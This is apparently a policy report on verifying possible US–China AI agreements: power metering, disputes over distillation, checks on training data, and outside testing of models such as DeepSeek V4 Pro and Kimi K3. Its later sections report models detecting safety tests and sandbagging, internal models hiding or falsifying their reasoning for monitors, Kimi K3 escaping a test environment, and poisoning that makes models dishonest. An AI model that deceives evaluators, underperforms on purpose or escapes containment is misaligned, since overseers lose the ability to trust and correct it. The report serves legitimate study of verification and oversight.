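Meters are better at showing change. Horinger's IT power rose from an estimated 42 MW in March 2026 to 170 MW in August as two more buildings started up. A meter would have recorded each increase on the day it happened, whereas satellite images left weeks of doubt.

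### Telling training from other uses

A limit on training would require monitors to distinguish it from inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Training keeps many chips busy for long periods, while the inference workload varies with the number of people using a model. In their main forecast for 2030, Smith and colleagues assume that training servers average 80% of their computing capability, that inference servers average 20%, and that an idle server draws 20% of its maximum power. If power rises linearly with use, training servers would average about 84% of their maximum power and inference servers about 36%.

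Monitors could not rely on this gap, because the 80% and 20% figures are modeling assumptions. Smith and colleagues widened their range for training because reliable data were scarce. After feedback from industry, they also modeled a case in which inference servers idle at 30% of maximum power and run at 30% of capability. That would raise the servers' average power to about 51% of maximum. An operator could make inference's power use look even more like training's by holding less urgent requests for quiet hours. Wood Mackenzie already describes inference in China as a continuous load on the grid.

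Chinese energy policy may blur the difference further. Wang (2026), in *今年上半年全社会用电量同比增长5.3%*, quotes the head of the National Energy Administration on plans to schedule non-urgent computing for times that suit the grid. Training can often wait, so its power use might rise and fall with the supply of solar power instead of staying level. Batteries could also hide the pattern from a meter at the grid connection by charging when the computers need less power and discharging when they need more.

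*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a different use for power meters. The operator would declare what its chips had computed, and monitors would rerun samples of that work on computers both sides trusted. They would then use power meters or other sensors to check whether the operator had left any of the site's computing out of its declaration. If the declared work should have needed 100 MW for a month and the site drew 170 MW, the operator would have to explain the other 70 MW.

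This method could work with existing chips, but it depends on predicting how much power a job should use, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem. Current estimates of the energy a chatbot uses per answer range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, according to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026). At those rates, 10 MW could answer from 80 million to a billion questions a day. An operator that overstated the energy needed for each answer could hide a considerable amount of training.

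ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require data centers to report how much electricity they use for training and how much for inference. Similar reports from China would give American monitors a specific claim to test, but they could not confirm it with meters alone.

### On-site generation and Chinese statistics

Data centers that generate their own electricity would not show up fully in grid data. A Cleanview study found that a third of planned American data centers would use power "behind the meter," meaning it does not pass through the utility's meter. Gas is the main source, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Chinese policy encourages renewable power plants to supply data centers directly. Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could hide a data center inside a power plant, where it might never draw power from the public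 grid.

Meters on the supply to the servers would record this electricity too, whatever its source, but China would have to let monitors install them. Without that access, American monitors could look for turbines, fuel deliveries or solar farms beside a data center. They would still have to estimate how much of the power went to computers.

Chinese electricity statistics are considered more reliable than some of the country's other figures. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's energy use with its reported economic growth and suggested that officials exaggerated the growth. But a cap on power for AI would give China a reason to report data center electricity under another heading.

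Chinese figures for data centers conflict. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* cites a state newspaper report that they used 200 TWh in 2020. Yet internet data services used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, close to their total for all of 2024. Data center use was growing quickly, so different definitions probably explain most of the discrepancy. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2026) also found that estimates of global consumption ranged from 196 to 1,200 TWh. An agreement would need its own definition of an AI data center and a list of sites, because national statistics could not settle a dispute about a particular building.

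Official figures can at least help monitors decide where to look. CCTV's *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重” 数字能源新型负荷爆发式增长* (2026) reports that eight national computing hubs and three zones that coordinate computing with power supply hold more than 85% of China's AI compute. It gives the national total as 2.45 million petaflops at the end of July 2026. If that total refers to 16-bit operations, the compute outside these areas is equivalent to at most about 370,000 H100s. That upper limit is over four times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger.

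### What a Chinese limit on power would be worth

China currently has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. At full power, the 1.8 million H100e would need about 4.6 to 5.7 GW, including cooling and other overheads, or less than 0.4% of China's record demand. Local grids can still be short of power, but nationally the number of chips limits Chinese AI much more than electricity does.

A cap on power could therefore constrain China very little. If China agreed to keep its AI data centers below 10 GW of IT power, they could hold nearly 4.8 million H100e at Horinger's efficiency. China would start from 1.8 million, and Huawei would need more than three years at its expected 2026 production rate to supply the rest. The United States would be making concessions for a limit that might have no effect until 2029, although imports or faster Chinese production could make it matter sooner.

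An equal cap might burden the United States more than China, because American data centers already use a larger share of their country's electricity. Smith and colleagues expect that share to reach 11.8% in 2030 (range 9.5–15.3%). They also expect data centers to account for about a third of the growth in American electricity use from 2024 to 2030.

China's electricity advantage is harder to value than chips, which a buyer can count, test and compare on price. The value of a Chinese megawatt left unused depends on whether China has chips to run on it, which the United States partly controls through its exports. Selling more Nvidia chips to China would make a cap on power a more meaningful concession, but each megawatt under the cap would also support more compute.

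Power equipment would be easier to price, because transformers and batteries have market prices and American buyers could inspect them. A deal for this equipment could help American data centers that are waiting for electricity, but it would not limit Chinese AI. If Washington wanted a limit, it would do better to seek both a cap on power at large declared sites and a declaration of the chips inside them, because it could not work out how much compute China had from either figure alone.

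## Training data and the dispute over copying American models

Unlike chips, which need buildings and power, a training set is only a collection of files. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging roughly four characters in English. That much text takes up around 60 terabytes and fits on two or three large hard drives. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice. A country can hand over a dataset and keep using its own copy, and if it promises to delete a dataset, it cannot easily prove that no copy remains.

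Among data practices, Washington and Beijing argue most about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. American companies say they have caught Chinese labs doing this on a large scale. The dispute shows what each side could learn about whether the other is keeping a promise about data.

### What the American companies reported

OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, for an investigation published in April 2025, that DeepSeek employees had circumvented its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. It added that DeepSeek's R1 model had "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with those of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that most of the adversarial distillation on its platform appeared to come from China. Google also reported a sharp rise in such attempts, not all of them from China,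 and said one campaign used more than 100,000 prompts.

Anthropic has published the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China.

| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab sought | How Anthropic identified the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
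| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fit its public product plans |

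A larger case followed in June. Anthropic alleged in a letter that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). ThePrint reported that by September Anthropic was accusing seven China-based labs, including the phone maker Xiaomi.

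The Alibaba figures work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronized timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. The resulting data would also be easy to hide, because at 2,000 tokens per exchange, all 28.8 million exchanges would take up about 230 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

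The US government took up the complaint in April 2026, when a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the American models each one targeted. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness," which falls short of alleging that Beijing directed them.

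### China's replies

Beijing has both denied the accusations and defended the practice. Its embassy called the April claims "pure slander," according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) also report the ministry's July claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and they object that the American agencies published no evidence. The six accused companies have said very little, and none responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

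Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes talks in Chengdu in July at which American officials raised the issue. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting on cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

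The two governments disagree partly about what counts as wrongdoing. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American labs routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions. The American complaint is that Chinese labs used false accounts and broke American companies' terms of use, which restrict using outputs to build competing models. A ban on all distillation would forbid normal engineering, so an agreement would have to specify whose outputs a developer could not use without permission and what counted as permission.

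### Who can see what

Anthropic's logs are good evidence that someone queried Claude, reasonable evidence of who it was, and weaker evidence that they trained a model on the answers. The evidence of training is strongest in the MiniMax case, because Anthropic detected the querying before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. That behavior fits a company gathering training data much better than one using Claude for ordinary work. Still, only MiniMax knows which answers it kept and which models it trained on them.

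Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attributions because the company described its methods but did not publish the logs. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses and campaigns for export controls on chips to China. Similar reports from OpenAI and Google make the general accusation more credible, but they do not confirm the figures for any particular lab. If the three agencies that signed the advisory relied on the companies' reports, it adds less evidence than their signatures suggest.

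Resellers make it harder to identify who is distilling a model. The House committee describes a market of Chinese "relay" services that send customers' requests to American models through their own accounts. The relay knows who the customer is, but the American company may see only the relay's accounts. One relay, CloseAI, advertises model distillation as a use of its service and counts Alibaba and Tencent among its customers. Another, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller relays and handles over $1 million of usage a day. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

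Beijing might see more than it admits, since the committee found that the relays' traffic runs over the state-owned carriers China Telecom and China Unicom. The committee concludes that this gives entities answerable to the state access to every prompt and output. That probably overstates what a carrier can see on its own, because encryption normally hides the content of such traffic, though not its destination. But Chinese authorities could demand a relay's customer records, so Beijing could enforce a promise against distillation if it wanted to.

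The clearest public evidence that American outputs entered Chinese models comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A separate Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that defense researchers also did this. Researchers disclosed the practice because no rule gave them a reason to hide it. If China banned it, they would probably stop mentioning it in their papers.

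The Shanghai example also shows that a violation could be small and still useful. A few accounts could collect the 5,000 answers in a week, while the alleged Alibaba campaign involved about 5,800 times as many exchanges. American companies could probably detect a return to industrial-scale distillation, but probably not a careful project aimed at one skill.

Washington could partly verify a mutual ban on distillation, but Beijing could verify almost none of it, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. An American developer can download one, run it on its own servers and train on its answers without sending any requests to China. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers already build products on Chinese open models. Americans usually worry about the opposite problem,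 that Chinese secrecy would keep the US from checking China's compliance.

### Four promises about data

A ban on distillation is one of several promises that either country could make about data.

| Promise | What would show a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to distill the other side's models | Coordinated queries, or traces of the outputs in a new model | The company queried, if it runs the model itself |
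| To exclude certain data, such as pathogen research | The forbidden files, or a model that can recite them | The developer, and inspectors it admits |
| To share a dataset | Missing, altered or low-quality files | The recipient |
| To disclose the sources of training data | Evidence of a source missing from the list | Anyone with independent evidence |

Of these commitments, a promise to exclude data is the hardest to verify. A model that knows a fact about a pathogen may have learned it from a forbidden paper, a textbook or another model's summary, so testing its abilities cannot show which files its developer used. A commitment to share data is easier to check, although the sender may withhold the most valuable files.

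The value of a Chinese promise not to distill American models is also uncertain. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms and data also mattered. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes, so American negotiators would not know how many chips such a promise was worth.

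### Testing a finished model

If inspectors cannot see the training data, they can look for traces of it in the model. A membership inference test asks whether a particular text was in the training set. It relies on the fact that models tend to predict text they have trained on more confidently than new text. The simplest version measures the model's average surprise, or loss:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

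Here n is the number of tokens in the text and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each token in turn. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text. The tester needs those probabilities. Anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, but companies often withhold them when they sell access to a closed one.

The test works poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several versions of it on models of up to 12 billion parameters whose training data were public. Most did barely better than guessing. The models had seen most texts only about once among billions of others, and texts outside the training data often overlapped with texts in it. Some apparent successes arose because the texts outside the training data were more recent, so the test was detecting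 their date.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Measuring how often a test wrongly flags a model would require running it on the same model trained without the disputed text, and no such model exists. They suggest planting random strings, known as canaries, before anyone collects the data. Suppose a company picks one string at random from 1,000 possibilities and puts it in its outputs. The chance that a rival's model would assign that string a higher probability than the other 999 by coincidence is 1 in 1,000. With two independent canaries, the chance of this happening for both is 1 in a million.

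A watermark applies a similar idea to all of a model's output by slightly favoring certain words in a secret pattern. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that the pattern carries over to a model trained on the watermarked text. With access to the model's weights, they could detect it with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. This could connect an American company's logs to a finished Chinese model without China's help, if the Chinese lab released the weights. A distiller could weaken the signal by paraphrasing the answers or mixing in more of its own data.

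Even a perfect watermark would miss some of what Anthropic described. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers to guide the training of its own model. A grade is only a number, so the new model would not learn any of Claude's wording from it.

### Proving what went into a model

Alternatively, the developer can prove what data it used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" and describes a method. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, containing the data in the order used, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It commits to these by giving the verifier a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the files. The verifier then chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints, reruns the training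 for each and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer saved.

The chance of catching a violation depends on how many training intervals it affects. Suppose the verifier reruns ten of 200 intervals, chosen at random, using 5% of the original training compute. If the developer used undeclared data in 20 intervals, the verifier has a 66% chance of picking at least one of them. The chance falls to 5% if the developer used undeclared data in only one.

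For this reason, Choi and colleagues added checks that need less computation. A model briefly memorizes data it has just trained on, so its loss on a batch should dip right after the point in training when the developer claims to have used it. If there is no dip, the developer probably did not train on that batch. The researchers also require the developer to fix the run's random starting point in advance, so it cannot choose one that would help it cheat. In experiments on small language models, the checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning, an earlier protocol for showing that someone had trained a model. The dip test is better at exposing data that the developer declared but never used than at exposing small amounts of secret data, because the verifier does not have the secret data to test.

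Reruns also rarely match exactly. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so a verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a cheater might hide a change within them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that removes the discrepancies by having the developer compute at higher precision and record how it rounded the results. The method reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Moonshot released a model in 2025 with about a trillion parameters, over 8,000 times as many.

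Other researchers want developers to use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a training calculation is correct while keeping the data secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method. Proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters. The method is far from practical for large models, which need many thousands of steps, each requiring far more computation.

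*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using computers that both countries trust. Rerunning training on them could also keep the data private. The paper says that detecting data and code designed to fool a partial rerun is an open problem. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared run was the only one, which is part of the wider problem of checking whole training runs.

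| Method | Access needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model's probabilities for each token | Close to guessing on large models |
| Canaries and watermarks | Control of the copied outputs, and ideally the new model's weights | Paraphrasing, and uses that copy no text |
| Rerunning samples of training | Data, code, checkpoints and suitable chips | Small violations outside the sample |
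| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and a commitment to the data | Far too slow for large models |

None of these methods shows where the declared data came from. If Alibaba declared a file of programming problems with worked solutions, a rerun could confirm that its model had trained on the file, but not whether Alibaba's engineers or Claude had written the solutions. An inspector might recognize Claude's style or find a watermark, but only by reading the file. Chinese labs could reasonably fear that American inspectors would learn how the labs choose and prepare data, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. American labs would object to Chinese inspectors for the same reason.

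### Disclosure in the European Union

The European Union already requires a weaker form of disclosure. Under its AI Act, companies that have released general-purpose models in the EU since August 2, 2025 must publish a summary of their training data, and those with older models have until August 2027. The rule covers open-weight models too, so it applies to Chinese developers that offer such models in the EU. Companies use the European Commission's template to list the main public datasets, the types of private data and, for text collected from the web, the largest 10% of domains by amount of content. They also list which AI models generated any synthetic data, which comes close to disclosing whether they distilled someone else's model.

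The Commission's AI Office checks these summaries. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the Act's preamble, the office is not supposed to review training data work by work when it checks compliance with the copyright rules. It can easily spot a blank section, but it is unlikely to discover from the summary alone that a company has left out a source.

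Lawsuits can reveal more about training data because American courts can order companies to produce internal records. Authors who sued Anthropic used this power to establish that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Neither Washington nor Beijing has such power over the other country's labs.

A US–China agreement could still use public summaries, because the American companies have logs to compare them with. If Alibaba had to name every outside model that supplied its training data and left out Claude, Anthropic could compare that declaration with the 28.8 million exchanges it says it recorded. Alibaba would then have to explain what the exchanges were for. To use this evidence in a dispute between governments, Anthropic would have to show at least some of its logs to officials from both countries, which would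 also reveal to Chinese labs how it had caught them.

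## Outside testing of Chinese and American models

Outsiders can test a finished model without knowing what data went into it. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American testers can download them and run any test they like, so a released Chinese model is much easier to examine than how Chinese chips are used. Chinese testers have a harder time because the leading American models are closed, so outsiders can reach them only through an interface the developer controls. Neither country can test a model that the other has not released.

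### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI, the US government's testing body, published at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. The first compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The last was a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Published | Chinese model | Result |
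|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek's models | Behind American models on performance, cost and security |
| Late 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with GPT-5, about eight months behind |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, about six months behind |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Far behind on hacking, the only skill tested |

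For V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from school testing called item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In CAISI's scoring, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI measured the lag in months by finding the American model that V4 Pro matched, which was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

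The gap varies greatly between benchmarks. The table gives some scores, in percent, from CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
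| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| PUMaC 2024 (high school competition mathematics) | 96 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 98 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of one point on the three mathematics benchmarks CAISI used, but by 36 points on PortBench. The mathematics problems have become too easy to show the differences between good models.

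### Disagreement about the gap

Other estimates of the Chinese lag are shorter, including DeepSeek's own estimate of two months for V4 Pro. A Mozilla report put the best Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. These figures cover different models and dates, and a small percentage gap can still mean a lag of many months if the average includes easy tests.

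Two facts support CAISI's longer estimate for V4 Pro. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them, including PortBench, were not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on their problems. But outsiders cannot check whether unpublished problems are fair. CAISI also gave its five fields equal weight, and weighting science most heavily would make the gap smaller.

The published margins of error may be too small as well. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, with a standard error of 0.9 points. About two weeks later, CAISI and UK AISI reported 24% for the same model and benchmark. They did not explain the difference, which may come from how they ran the test.

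Some of the criticism concerns CAISI's independence. When the first evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in a statement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that "American AI dominates." Beijing could reasonably doubt the impartiality of a tester overseen by a minister who says this. Yet CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known attacks that plant malicious instructions in the material a model is working on, whereas in 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American models to follow such instructions.

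CAISI's future is less certain. Hsiao (2026) described a June order to stop publishing capability reports in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, although the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained to Lutnick that the center had lost two directors in four months and no longer published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November the center had a new name and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. China would have little reason to accept test results from such a body under an agreement unless China could repeat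 the tests.

### What each side can test

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models through cloud services, using versions whose developers had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests. The public does not get these versions, so Chinese testers presumably have to use the filtered ones. They could therefore underestimate what an American model can do for its owner, especially in hacking or biology.

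A delay of even a few days in publishing a model's weights can limit outside testing. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, but planned to publish its weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates, and the testers ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. K3 scored 32.2% on that benchmark, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain the gap.

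Chinese researchers test American models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues examined 13 models for risks such as hacking, deception and copying themselves to other machines. Four were closed American models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. The researchers found that models could quickly solve easy and moderately difficult hacking challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning.

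That finding soon went out of date because the study covered only models available by the end of January. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. To keep their results current, Chinese testers would need steady access to new American models, but American companies can withdraw that access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it could try to close whatever route the laboratory used.

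Some Chinese models are closed too. Liu and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao as proprietary, and American testers face the same restrictions with them. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the United States would lose most of its advantage in testing.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of Mills's more than two dozen sources said the models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

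CAISI's comparisons cover only released models, so they miss this difference. The gap between what the two countries actually have depends on how long each holds its models back:

real gap = gap between released models + American delay − Chinese delay

If American companies finished their models six months before release and Chinese companies finished theirs one month before, a measured gap of eight months would mean a real gap of 13 months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long either delay is.

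Outsiders can still learn something about a hidden model from its output. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. But the company decides which results to publish, and a proof about prime numbers would tell a country little about whether the model has secret hacking ability.

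The United States has to worry about chips China might hide, but China has at least as much reason to worry about hidden models, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models while the strongest American ones are kept inside two companies. On the first day of an agreement, Washington could examine most of the models China had released. To offer Beijing the same, it would have to open American companies' systems to Chinese testers or persuade Beijing to trust someone else's results.

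### Why a low score proves little

A test normally gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. A high score is good evidence of ability, provided the model did not cheat.

Prompting alone can change a score. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that asked for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. The software around the model and the length of each attempt also affect scores. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and limits on how much text a model can process. A company or army that wanted the best result could spend more on each attempt.

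Testers who make only a few attempts can also miss a capability by chance, whereas an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, there was a 35% chance of seeing no success in ten attempts. Testers would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

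Further training can change a model after the test. Liu and colleagues found that corrupting only 1–5% of the data used in further training could make a model dishonest even on unrelated subjects. In another experiment, they cut a measure of how far persuasion shifted opinions by up to 62% without reducing general ability. A developer could therefore change a model's behavior in one area while its other scores stayed much the same. Anyone with an open model's weights can also remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so refusal tests measure only how the model behaves before that change.

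Some models can also recognize when they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this ability in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the test scenario was probably fictional. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

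Testers often read a model's written reasoning to catch this. However, Mills' sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warns that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. Chinese testers of American models would face the same problem.

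A test can also overstate a model's ability if the developer trained it on the benchmark's problems, because the score then partly reflects memory. This is one reason to trust unpublished problems more. Models can also cheat. Khanna's letter cites a researcher who found in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, and that it had no guardrails to prevent cheating. Testers would have to check how a model got a high score before treating the score as evidence of a violation.

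### What a promise about capability could require

A ceiling would forbid models above a certain score. For example, the United States and China might agree not to release any model that can take full control of the target in more than ten of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did so in none of the tasks and the leading American models averaged 20, so the limit would at first bind only the United States. A repeatable score above the ceiling would be strong evidence of a breach, but a lower score would not prove compliance. Better tools might push an open-weight model over the limit after thousands of people had downloaded it.

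A ceiling on a public benchmark would also give developers a reason to train models to fail it deliberately. Unpublished problems would make that harder, but the accused country would then have to trust problems written by its accuser. Each government could write half of the problems and reveal them after the test so that both could check the scoring, but they would then need new problems for every test.

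A delay could mean waiting a fixed period before releasing a finished model. The release date is public, but only the developer knows when it finished the model. A delay in training is just as hard to confirm. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, but outsiders cannot verify this from the released model. They would have to monitor the company's computers, so negotiators might prefer to limit compute directly.

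China might instead promise to keep its released models at least six months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro is eight months behind by CAISI's measure, which would meet the promise, but only two months behind by DeepSeek's own, which would break it. The two governments would have to agree on the benchmarks and their weights before setting the number of months.

A promise to test each model before release and publish the results would be the easiest to check, because anyone could see if a model was released without a report. It would also be a considerable change for China. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The review found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results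 available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

The two countries have no common test to put in such an agreement. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led Chinese benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and false statements. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to hand over key documents about the framework. If each government could choose its own test in secret, a company could comply by passing an easy one. Even a demanding test would not limit what a company could build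 unless the agreement also set consequences for failing it.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A company could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one. With open weights, a verifier can use a hash, or digital fingerprint, to confirm that it tested exactly the files the company published. The hash does not show which model the company runs for its customers. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because that seemed to be the version Z.ai itself offered, but it did not query Z.ai's service to confirm this.

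Comparing benchmark scores is a poor way to identify a model. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro come from different companies, yet their scores differ by no more than two points on four of the five benchmarks in the table above. On CTF-Archive, which has 285 tasks, GLM-5.2's score has a standard error of 2.9 points. Scores from two separate runs with that standard error would have to differ by about eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

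A verifier would learn more by sending the same prompts to the tested copy and the public service and comparing the answers word by word, or comparing the probabilities behind each word where the company reveals them. The verifier would need ordinary-looking accounts and prompts, because a company that recognized them could send the verifier's requests to the approved model and everyone else's to another. This method cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

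To test internal models, the verifier would need the developer to cooperate by giving it access. The developer could give inspectors a hash of the weights during the test and later let them rerun a random sample of the model's recorded work, much as in the proposed checks on training. If a different model had produced 1% of the recorded answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a developer could leave a stronger model's work out of the records, so inspectors would also need to account for all the company's computing.

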